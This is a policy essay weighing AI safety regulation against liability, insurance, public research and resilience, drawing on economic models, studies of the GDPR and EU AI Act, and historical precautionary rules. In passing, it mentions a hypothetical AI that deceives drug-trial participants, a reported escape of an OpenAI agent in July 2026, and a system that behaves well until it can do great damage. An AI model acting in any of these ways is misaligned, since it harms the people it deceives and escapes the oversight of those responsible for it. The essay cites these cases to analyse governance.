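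Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, making it larger doesn't change the firm's choice. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this point about AI in Noema, arguing that a company that would go bankrupt after killing a million people has no further financial reason to avoid killing more.

The gap narrows as developers grow richer. A developer worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for all the harm in the example. But a catastrophe could cost more. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer's value would probably also collapse after its product caused a disaster.

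A safety rule avoids this problem because it applies to firms whatever their assets. But the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Imagine three developers whose products could do $100 million, $400 million and $900 million of harm. A developer that spends $20 million on care has a 1-in-20 chance of causing that harm, one that spends $30 million has a 1-in-30 chance, and so on. Ideally, the three would spend $10 million, $20 million and $30 million respectively. A regulator that knows only the average harm would make each spend about $21.6 million, which is too much for the safest developer and too little for the most dangerous one.

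The table shows the total cost of care and expected harm, in millions of dollars. The lowest possible total is 120.

| | Developers can pay, but victims sue in only 64% of cases | Victims always sue, but each developer has only $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 123 | 295 |
| A uniform standard alone | 129.6 | 129.6 |
| Both | 122.5 | 129.6 |

When the developers can pay damages, the best policy combines liability with a standard of only $10 million. The standard makes the safest developer spend a little more, and the threat of lawsuits makes the other two spend well above it. When they cannot pay, the standard has to go back up to $21.6 million, and liability adds nothing. Shavell proves both results more generally. The results support light rules combined with liability when the harm is short-term, and stricter rules when it is catastrophic.

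However, the regulator in Shavell's model knows the average harm and how much a given amount of care reduces the risk. Nobody knows either figure for an AI catastrophe, so a regulator could easily set a standard that costs a great deal and prevents little harm.

### Short horizons and capture

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that governments would even try to set the right standard. Most victims of an existential catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born, who don't vote in the next election, and organised groups at home get more attention. At a 2023 Senate hearing on AI, senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the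 effect on jobs.

Tabarrok expects governments to restrict civilian AI while racing to build military AI, as they did with nuclear technology. He also thinks even a successful safety campaign can backfire. In 1970, US environmentalists won a law that requires federal agencies to review the effects of projects. Tabarrok says the law now exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind farms, so it hinders clean energy.

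Readers of his essay challenged this argument. One pointed out that a government decides separately whether to regulate companies and whether to build military AI, and that slower commercial progress would slow military AI too. Another asked why anyone should trust firms instead, since they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that the value of a business depends on its distant future. For example, a farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This analogy fits catastrophe poorly because the farmer owns the soil, whereas most of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on other people, and a developer's value cannot drop below zero. Tabarrok accepts that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

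Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know how often it goes wrong, but want to try it because they expect a worse outcome without it. He thought Tabarrok had not explained what would happen if nobody regulated AGI. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted Kokotajlo's reasoning. He thought the strictest rules had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either through totalitarian control or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The comparison is reasonable, but someone who puts the risk of catastrophe without regulation at 10 percent should accept much less risk from regulation than someone who puts it at 80 percent.

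The exchange also showed that the two sides are closer than Tabarrok's title suggests. Kokotajlo does not want more AI regulation in general, and he has said the most likely outcome is regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the rules. His minimal proposal would require developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems have the intended goals. His maximal proposal is a single United Nations project for all AGI research, whose members would vote on each large training run.

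Tabarrok's objections are much stronger against the UN project than against a duty to publish. The project would give governments direct control of a powerful technology, which they could turn to military use. Under a duty to publish, officials approve nothing, so companies and lobby groups have less to gain by influencing them. Kokotajlo adds that a simple pause would be harder to capture than a system of tests and mitigations, which the largest companies could shape so that it never stopped them. But a simpler rule is also less precise, and would do more damage if the danger turned out to be a false alarm.

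### Rules that misdirect safety work

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses invented stories to show how a safety law could make catastrophe more likely. In one, a researcher worries that her company's new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager orders her to work instead on the model's slight difficulty recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator will not approve the launch until she fixes it. The rules predate the technique that worries her. In another story, a small lab cannot get permission to use computing power for harmless research into how models work, while defence contractors with long-standing government contacts easily get permission for their own computing.

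The stories show how a rule could backfire, but not how often it would. Both involve an agency whose approval is required. An agency without that power cannot hold up a launch over a minor flaw, though it can still waste a safety team's time on paperwork. Legislators could exempt safety research, but officials would then have to decide what qualifies, and a small lab might struggle to persuade them. It would take data on earlier technology laws to tell whether such rules burden small firms more in practice.

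Regulation can also encourage innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of unpredictable lawsuits discourages firms from entering a market. A safety standard can help if firms that comply with it face lower penalties or none. This could work for a diagnostic tool with known failures. It is riskier for frontier models because, as Weil warns, a developer that can gain legal protection by meeting a standard has reason to do only what the standard requires.

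### Rules that freeze early ideas

Other critics worry more about officials' timing than their motives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* criticizes "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which legislators adopt a solution before they understand the problem. The institute, a free-market think tank, wants regulators to first prove that a problem is substantial and then find its cause. For example, if a facial recognition system makes more mistakes with one racial group, a rule requiring staff to correct each mistake would leave the cause in place, while better training data might remove it.

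Early categories can also become outdated. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that current AI laws use methods developed for older systems that analyse large data sets, and that these methods fit language models badly. In their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Narayanan and Kapoor give the simpler example of insurers, who use AI both to make important decisions about people and to read scanned forms. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" therefore burdens a harmless use along with a serious one. But they also credit a US law of 2000 with helping online commerce grow by making electronic signatures legally valid.

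These are good reasons to study a short-term harm before writing a rule against it. They are less persuasive for extinction, because nobody can demonstrate that harm before it happens. The Competitive Enterprise Institute itself expects existential risks to need special and possibly more aggressive measures.

Waiting for a better rule can also mean acting too late. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises the head of Anthropic for recommending transparency rules first and binding ones later, although he expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. Nearly three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the passage of California's transparency law in September 2025. If binding rules took as long, they would arrive after the danger Amodei described. But a legislature that hurries may write a rule that soon becomes outdated, and it would then have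 to amend the rule faster than legislatures usually do.

### Rules that stop at the border

A national law cannot bind foreign developers. In another story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the United States shuts down its AI companies, the research moves to countries that care less about safety, and within one to four years the danger is as great as before. Many US politicians and companies conclude that safety rules would give China the lead.

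Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that being ahead makes a country safer than oversight would. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safety rules gains only a short advantage. Abiri's evidence that rules barely slow companies down is weaker. Part of it comes from a pilot of a voluntary US framework, where 67 percent of participants said the framework had streamlined their work, but companies that like a voluntary framework may still find a binding rule costly.

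Fast imitation weakens the argument for deregulating to stay ahead, but it also weakens the argument for strict limits set by one country alone, because it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that restrictions gain little time. It strengthens the case for international agreements and for defences that work no matter who built the model.

Liability has a similar problem. Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that strict liability could drive developers abroad, and that victims may be unable to collect from a foreign company with no assets in their country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's court judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would sign one.

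### Making developers pay for near misses

Some scholars favour liability because they doubt that anyone can write good rules in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI systems behave differently as their data and surroundings change, so some harms appear only after release, and that lawyers have neglected remedies for these harms. Relying on remedies after the fact is reasonable for harms that people survive. Liability can cover catastrophe too only if it influences developers before the disaster.

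Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes punitive damages for near misses, to give developers a reason to prevent catastrophes so large that nobody could collect damages afterward. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A court awards them $10 million in compensation. It also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The court adds that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million per victim.

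A jury would have to estimate the same kind of risk as a regulator, but it would know how the system had failed. Weil also prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, developers need only follow established safety practices, and nobody yet knows practices that would make very capable AI safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better ones. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that it would duplicate insurance that people already have, at extra cost to ordinary users, and that victims could end up worse off if that cost exceeds the gain in safety.

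US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they resist punitive awards many times the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules, unless Congress overrides state law. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards may be unconstitutional and would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix.

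The proposal also depends on how often near misses occur. If only one such deployment in ten produced a near miss, an award of $2 billion would make a developer expect to pay only $200 million. Shavell's rule for firms that often escape lawsuits would raise the award to $20 billion, which a developer worth $10 billion could not pay either. Weil accepts that his method fails where warnings are unlikely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he adds that developers might learn to eliminate the warnings without reducing the danger much.

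Liability would still require substantial government action. Developers will change their behaviour only if they expect to pay damages, and courts may take too long to establish that they will, so Weil wants legislatures to settle the rules early. He also thinks governments may have to regulate open-weight models directly. Courts will not hold a company responsible if its release pushes rivals into a more reckless race that leads to an accident.

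### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make developers pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose the law required the $10 billion developer to carry $150 billion of cover. A fair premium for a 0.1 percent risk would be $150 million. The $50 million precaution, which halves the risk, would save $75 million in premiums, so the developer would have a reason to buy it. This works only if the insurer has the money to pay a claim and can tell that the risk has halved.

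Weil's 2026 essay recommends compulsory insurance instead of private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors and would prefer lenient ones, as sellers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it underestimates a developer's risk. In 1894, fire insurers backed the testing laboratory now known as UL because they lost money when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down.

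Under Weil's plan, government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge which models are safe. However, an insurer can also go bankrupt, so it has little reason to charge for losses larger than its capital. Weil concedes that premiums would barely reflect the most extreme risks and wants public oversight to deal with them. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damage from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as US nuclear operators must after an accident at any reactor. This would increase the money available and give each developer an interest in its rivals' safety. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds to cover some of the losses that ordinary insurance cannot.

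*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is more cautious about insurance in general, although Trout works for a company that insures AI. Firms with insurance have less reason to be careful, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring more than offsets this. Trout would require cover for catastrophes rather than routine accidents, ideally from a specialised insurer that the major developers jointly own. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

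Weil would start with harms that insurers can afford to cover, because he expects the same precautions to help against larger ones. The OpenAI agent's escape in July 2026 gives his view some support, since better containment would help against both a limited break-in and a far more serious one. But small and large harms could require different precautions. A system that behaves well until it can do great damage would lead to few claims for small harms, so its premiums would stay low.

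Neither version is likely to develop without a law. Developers have little reason to insure against losses they could never pay, and insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. To set those charges, the government would have to estimate a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate.

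### Public research and resilience

Liability and insurance encourage developers to use safety methods, but a company that invents a new method cannot easily stop its rivals from copying it. Companies therefore invest too little in safety research, as they do in other knowledge that everyone can use. Weil recommends prizes and public funding to make up the shortfall. Research can begin before there is any warning, but it prevents harm only if developers adopt the results, and someone may have to require them to.

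Researchers also need information that companies hold. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that little is known about how criminals use AI, and that the best-known database of AI incidents relies on news reports. Better monitoring might itself require regulation, such as a duty to report failures.

Resilience, the other main alternative, has precedents in computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and people responded by improving software and rewarding those who reported flaws, rather than by limiting access to computers. In their second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long searched for flaws on a larger scale than people can. Attackers could use these tools freely, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. Whether defenders keep this advantage with AI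 depends on organisations such as schools and hospitals, which often cannot afford good defences.

A government needs more cooperation to build resilience than to impose a restriction. A president can sometimes block a product with one order, but protecting every hospital takes legislation, money and years of work by many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at this. Tabarrok's argument about short horizons also applies to resilience, because a government that ignores distant catastrophes will not spend much on preparing for them. Some resilience measures also carry risks. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support open models so that more people can use AI for defence, but accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

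All four alternatives would work better with some regulation. Insurers need to know what a model can do, courts need records of how it failed, and researchers and defenders need early reports of incidents. A disclosure rule could supply much of this information, so even people who prefer the alternatives may need one first.

### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Supporters of a light rule sometimes defend it as a first step, because legislators who have approved a reporting requirement may find it easier to vote for limits on dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan are alarmed by a similar prospect, since they expect governments that start to restrict AI models to keep demanding more power. But a weak rule could also make stricter ones less likely, if legislators decide that AI is already regulated enough.

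Some laws have become stricter after they were introduced, and others have been relaxed. In Weil's account, US nuclear law became stricter. Congress limited the liability of nuclear operators in 1957, and after 1974 stronger safety rules almost entirely stifled the industry. With encryption, the US government began with strict export controls and sought access to private messages, but court rulings and later administrations removed the restrictions. Even where a strict rule followed a weak one, the weak rule may not have caused it, because a change in public opinion could have produced both.

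Psychologists have studied a related question in individuals by testing whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, known as the foot-in-the-door effect. Beaman and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in 1983 and found mixed evidence, with some results in the opposite direction. Even a clear effect would be weak evidence about legislatures, which have parties, lobbyists and elections to consider.

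Weak rules can prepare for strong ones in a more practical way, by giving governments information. A government cannot limit dangerous models unless it knows who can build them, and reporting duties and whistleblower protections can reveal alarming behaviour. These benefits are uncertain, because companies may publish vague safety plans that commit them to nothing, and they can report only the incidents they detect. Campaigning for a weak bill may also take time away from a stronger one, although endorsing a bill takes an organisation very little effort. Because the evidence is so mixed, legislators should support a weak rule only if it would be worth having even without a stronger one later.

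## Natural experiments: what technology rules have cost in innovation

A light rule is worth having for its own sake only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Economists have measured part of that cost, the innovation that firms abandon, using natural experiments from earlier technology laws.

### How the comparison works

Suppose EU startups close 100 investment deals a month before a new law and 90 after it, while US startups, which the law doesn't cover, go from 200 to 220. EU deals fell by 10 percent and US deals rose by 10 percent, so the law's estimated effect is a drop of 20 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that EU deals would also have grown by 10 percent without the law. That assumption fails if something else affects only one group at the same time, such as a recession in Europe. The comparison also fails if the law affects US deals.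 If investors move deals from Europe to the United States, for example, the estimate counts each deal twice, as a European loss and an American gain. Firms may also react years before a law applies, so the "before" figures may already include some of its effect. The total value of deals is an especially unreliable measure because a few large deals can dominate it. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts very large deals at about 73 percent of global AI investment by value, so the number of deals is often a safer measure.

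Much of the evidence concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It restricts how firms use personal data and applies to any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever the firm is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

### Apps that left and apps that never came

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

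The apps that left were little used and together held only about 3 percent of the market. The missing new apps probably mattered more. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a law that raises costs also discourages some that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues put these figures into a model of demand in which one app can partly replace another. They estimate that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps.

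It is less clear that the GDPR caused all this. Because the law applies worldwide, Janßen and colleagues had no good comparison group. They compared developers by country and found that 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared within a year, against 38 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU. They take this as a sign that the law's effects spread everywhere, but any worldwide cause unrelated to the law would produce the same pattern.

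A group at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that apps may have disappeared because Google was clearing out old and poor-quality ones for the first time in the store's ten years. The number of apps dropped by more than 116,000 on a single day in March 2018, well before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, saw no similar fall in its own store. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as apps that did not. However, Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so either the GDPR or Google's clear-out could explain the difference. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements. The law therefore drove out some apps, but the survey can't show how many.

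The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's clear-out. Janßen and colleagues report that new arrivals in Apple's store also dropped by about half by late 2018, which a clear-out at Google can't explain. A maturing market may explain part of that drop, since the total number of apps in Apple's store had been shrinking since 2016.

The benefit to users is also uncertain. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 to 44 percent. Part of that fall continued an earlier trend, and Janßen and colleagues did not estimate how much the rest was worth to users.

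### Venture investment after the GDPR

The studies of venture capital have a better comparison group. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared investment in EU and US startups from 2014 to 2019. After May 2018, the number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. Deals by EU investors fell by 13 percent, but that drop was not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Two of the researchers had support from Data Catalyst, a think tank.

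*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a sample of 97,717 deals and an estimated loss of about $1.6 billion in US investment a year, though the retreat eased over time. New companies that had never raised money lost more than those seeking a further round. US investors partly offset the decline by joining more deals led by Europeans, who could presumably judge the legal risk better.

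Something other than the GDPR could have made Europe less attractive to US investors in 2018. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) added a third comparison, between industries that rely heavily on personal data and industries that don't. This cancels out anything that hurt all European startups equally, such as a recession. The number of financing rounds with US investors and no European investors still fell by 19 percent in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the others. This is the most convincing of the GDPR results, and it may understate the loss because the law also applies to the less exposed industries.

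Some of the money probably went to American startups instead, so the 19 percent figure doesn't measure a worldwide loss. A European government would still count that shift as a loss of funding and of investors who know foreign markets, but the loss of inventions worldwide is smaller and could be close to zero.

### Liability and the supply of materials for implants

The risk of lawsuits can also discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in this risk. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued the chemical company DuPont instead, because it had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Other suppliers saw that they could be sued too, and many stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

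Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding the jaw and breast implants targeted by the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. They also fell relative to implant patents by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, so it is less likely that the decline happened because patients had lost interest in implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that played no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

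Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't estimate how many injuries the added caution prevented. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, the added caution would have had to save about 410 lives a year, or prevent an equivalent amount of injury, to offset that loss.

The result is a warning for Weil's plan to make AI developers strictly liable, though it doesn't show that liability usually harms innovation. The two earlier large studies, one of them by Galasso and Luo, found that higher liability risk was associated with more research and patenting on average, partly because it made safer products more valuable. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later paper by Galasso and Luo on lawsuits against device makers, found that defendants and their competitors introduced fewer products in the affected categories.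 But the firms kept patenting at the same rate and seem to have moved towards safer devices. Implants were unusual because the suppliers earned little from them and so had little to lose by leaving the market.

### What happened after the EU proposed the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Researchers have mostly looked for effects of the proposal, which imposed no duties on companies, so their studies can detect only what companies and investors did in anticipation of the Act. The studies' findings differ, largely because they measure different things.

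The most negative evidence concerns new companies. Records of more than 55,000 AI startups from 2005 to 2023 in Crunchbase, a commercial database, show that significantly fewer AI startups were formed in the EU relative to the United States after the announcement. The same data show only a slight and temporary effect of the GDPR. But ChatGPT also launched after the announcement, and the boom that followed may have favoured American founders whatever the EU did. Databases also tend to list young companies late, which would exaggerate the fall if the delay is longer in Europe.

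In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) tracked approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture funding in health care over six years. They found no sustained, significant change after the Act was announced, although average values in their OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries. This is some evidence against an immediate shock. But medical devices take years to develop, and their makers already had to comply with strict safety rules, so a mere proposal would probably affect them less than it would affect a new software company.

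*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, uses an event study to measure how share prices moved around the April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. Companies with both a deep presence in the EU and fast hiring of AI staff earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for those with high-risk AI or earlier experience of compliance. Investors apparently expected such companies to cope better with the new law.

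The study compares companies with one another, so its result doesn't mean investors thought the law was good for AI. If the proposal had cut the value of a typical AI company by 2 percent and that of an experienced European one by 1 percent, the experienced company would still have done better by comparison. It might also gain customers from rivals that left the market, which would benefit its shareholders but reduce competition.

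The most favourable results for the EU come from *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. For the GDPR, they compared privacy and security patents in 2015–17 with those in 2019–22. For the AI Act, they compared AI patents in 2016–20 with those in 2021. They repeated both comparisons for patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, which they treat as a sign of quality.

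| Growth in patent applications | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security, all patents | 23% | 47% |
| Privacy and security, higher quality | 71% | 44% |
| AI, all patents | 98% | 79% |
| AI, higher quality | 127% | 105% |

These figures are good evidence that European inventors kept working, but weak evidence of what the laws did. The AI comparison covers only one year after the proposal, and work on many of the inventions in that year's applications must have begun before it. AI patents in the rest of the world grew by 102 percent, slightly more than in the EU. European governments were also subsidising AI and computer chips, and Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the subsidies from those of the regulation. The GDPR is a cleaner test because it had no matching subsidy. But a privacy law gives firms a reason to buy privacy and security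 technology, so that technology could flourish while advertising-funded apps disappeared.

Tomić and Dragičević also asked why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they attribute 1.7 percent of the gap to regulation, with an uncertainty range of −4 to +9.7 percent. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each account for 34 to 51 percent. The shares add up to about 155 percent because the factors overlap.

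The 1.7 percent figure is evidence against the claim that Europe lags mainly because it regulates too much, but it isn't an estimate of the AI Act's effect. It is based on an OECD index of how far a country's general rules restrict competition, and nearly all the data predate the Act. The effect of regulation also need not be trivial, since the margin of error includes 9.7 percent of the research gap. That gap had grown to 1.4 percent of GDP by 2023, so regulation could account for about 0.14 percent of GDP every year.

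These findings could all be true. Patents come largely from established companies, and the share-price study suggests that experienced companies expected to do relatively well. If the Act discouraged founders more than incumbents, the number of startups could fall while total patenting kept rising. That would fit the GDPR evidence, in which new companies lost the most investment. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the studies' different years and comparison groups could also explain the disagreement.

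### Compliance costs and who estimates them

Several estimates of the AI Act's cost to companies come from the industries that would have to pay it. COCIR, a trade association for medical equipment makers, predicted that the proposed Act would raise already high compliance costs by 30 to 40 percent and that European patients would wait three times as long as Americans for AI devices. Graham and Nur Akcan found no clear change in approvals, but this does not refute COCIR's predictions because the Act's duties did not yet apply.

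Small companies have the strongest complaint. The Act bases duties on what a product does, regardless of the company's size. TechRound's *Experts Comment*, an article in the startup press, puts the cost of checking that a high-risk system complies at six figures. A cost of €100,000 would be a tenth of annual revenue for a startup that earns €1 million a year and 0.001 percent for a company that earns €10 billion.

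The total burden depends on how many systems count as high-risk. The European Commission expected 5 to 15 percent, according to the FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere*, while nearly a third of the EU startups in one survey thought theirs would qualify. If 100 startups had one product each and an assessment cost €100,000, they would spend between €0.5 million and €1.5 million in total under the Commission's estimate, but over €3 million if the founders are right. Founders may misread the law, but a startup that wrongly believes it is covered may still pay lawyers or drop the product.

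Surveys of founders and investors mostly record what they believe. KI Verband, the German AI association, reported that 73 percent of the venture investors it surveyed expected the Act to make European startups less competitive. Investors who expect this may invest less even if they are wrong, but their answers are still forecasts from people with an interest in lighter rules.

Reports of past delays are somewhat better evidence. Rachyl Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, describes surveys by The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies. Nearly 60 percent of the European companies said that regulation had delayed their products, as did 44 percent of the American ones, which had no comparable federal AI law. The gap of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of Europe's stricter rules than the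 60 percent, though it covers all technology regulation. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, mostly because of rules on data handling and safety checks. Some of those features may have been ones legislators wanted to stop.

TechRound reports that the association's February 2026 survey put average losses from legal uncertainty at between €94,000 and €322,000 a year per company. The respondents included British developers, who come under the Act only if their products reach the EU market. The figure also relies on companies' guesses about what they would have earned under clearer law.

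### How far the results apply to frontier models

The GDPR covers millions of companies, and much of its measured cost comes from small companies that never started. A frontier-model law such as California's covers only a handful of very large developers. Suppose ten developers each hire 20 people at $500,000 a year per person to write safety plans and report incidents, for a total of $100 million a year. This spending would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. A rule that delays a release could cost far more. If a new model would bring its users $50 billion of benefits a year, each month of delay would cost them more than $4 billion. So the cost of a rule for frontier models probably depends much more on whether officials can delay a release than on how much paperwork they require.

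The implant case may be a better guide to frontier models than the GDPR, even though it involved lawsuits rather than a safety rule. A few large companies supplied a material that many smaller ones needed, as AI developers now supply models to hospitals, schools and software companies. If a strict rule or heavy liability makes a developer withdraw from a risky market, the smaller companies lose their supplier even if the law exempts them. Tomić and Dragičević mention that Meta and Apple cited EU regulation in 2024 when they held back AI products from Europe. A developer that earns most of its income from such customers has more reason to stay than DuPont did. Legislators could copy the 1998 exemption by making the company that builds a medical tool responsible for most of its failures. But for a catastrophe that starts with the model itself, such an exemption would remove the developer's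 reason to be careful.

A privacy law can also protect Europeans even when it drives investment away. If a startup that relies on personal data moves to the United States and stops serving Europeans, they lose its product but keep their privacy. But a frontier AI developer that moves abroad can still endanger them.

Few of these studies put a value on the harm that a rule or lawsuit prevented, so even a large loss of innovation can't show that a law was a mistake. Researchers could often estimate that value for short-term harm, for example by counting data breaches or device injuries before and after a law, as they count patents. Galasso and Luo have made a start by finding evidence that lawsuits led to safer devices.

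## Historical comparison: earlier precautionary rules and how they turned out

Natural experiments usually cover only a few years of a rule's effects. Some older precautionary rules have been in place for decades, long enough to check whether the danger was real, what the rule cost, and whether officials loosened it as they learned more. In all four cases below, people acted before anyone could measure the risk well.

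### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. At a 1973 conference, some worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into a highly infectious one. Nobody had seen this happen or had a firm basis for estimating the danger. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in science, and everyone observed it.

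Seven months later, 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with containment rules, which were stricter for experiments that seemed more hazardous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, though most companies followed them voluntarily.

Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the guidelines had proved unnecessarily restrictive by 1978. The NIH revised them that December and added a procedure for further changes, with public notice and an open committee meeting. In 1980 it relaxed containment for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies, and in 1981 it exempted research with that strain altogether. Most of the field was therefore free of the rules within five years.

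The burden on research seems to have been modest. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, wrote the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. In it, he estimates a delay of two or three years at most. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they had no clear procedure for revision, so proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. Fredrickson adds that the limits on experiments made it harder to find out how dangerous the experiments were. Gans later modelled this problem for AI.

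The absence of accidents before 1981 doesn't show whether the guidelines worked or were never needed. Better evidence came after the NIH relaxed them, when laboratories did the same experiments with much less containment and the feared epidemics did not follow. For most of this research, the moratorium and guidelines turned out to be unnecessary, but they imposed a fairly small burden.

Two circumstances helped the NIH loosen the rules quickly. By 1981, some of the scientists who had called for caution at Asilomar were campaigning to make the guidelines voluntary. There was also no federal statute to repeal. Congress had considered bills ranging from laboratory licensing to a total moratorium, but none reached a floor vote in either house.

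The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, as it did after a researcher tried an unauthorised gene treatment on two patients in 1980. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so similar guidelines for them would need a different penalty.

### Drug approval

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, was sold in 46 countries. Its sellers advertised it as completely safe until its ban in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. By the usual estimate, it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Only 17 of those children were born in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still reviewing the drug.

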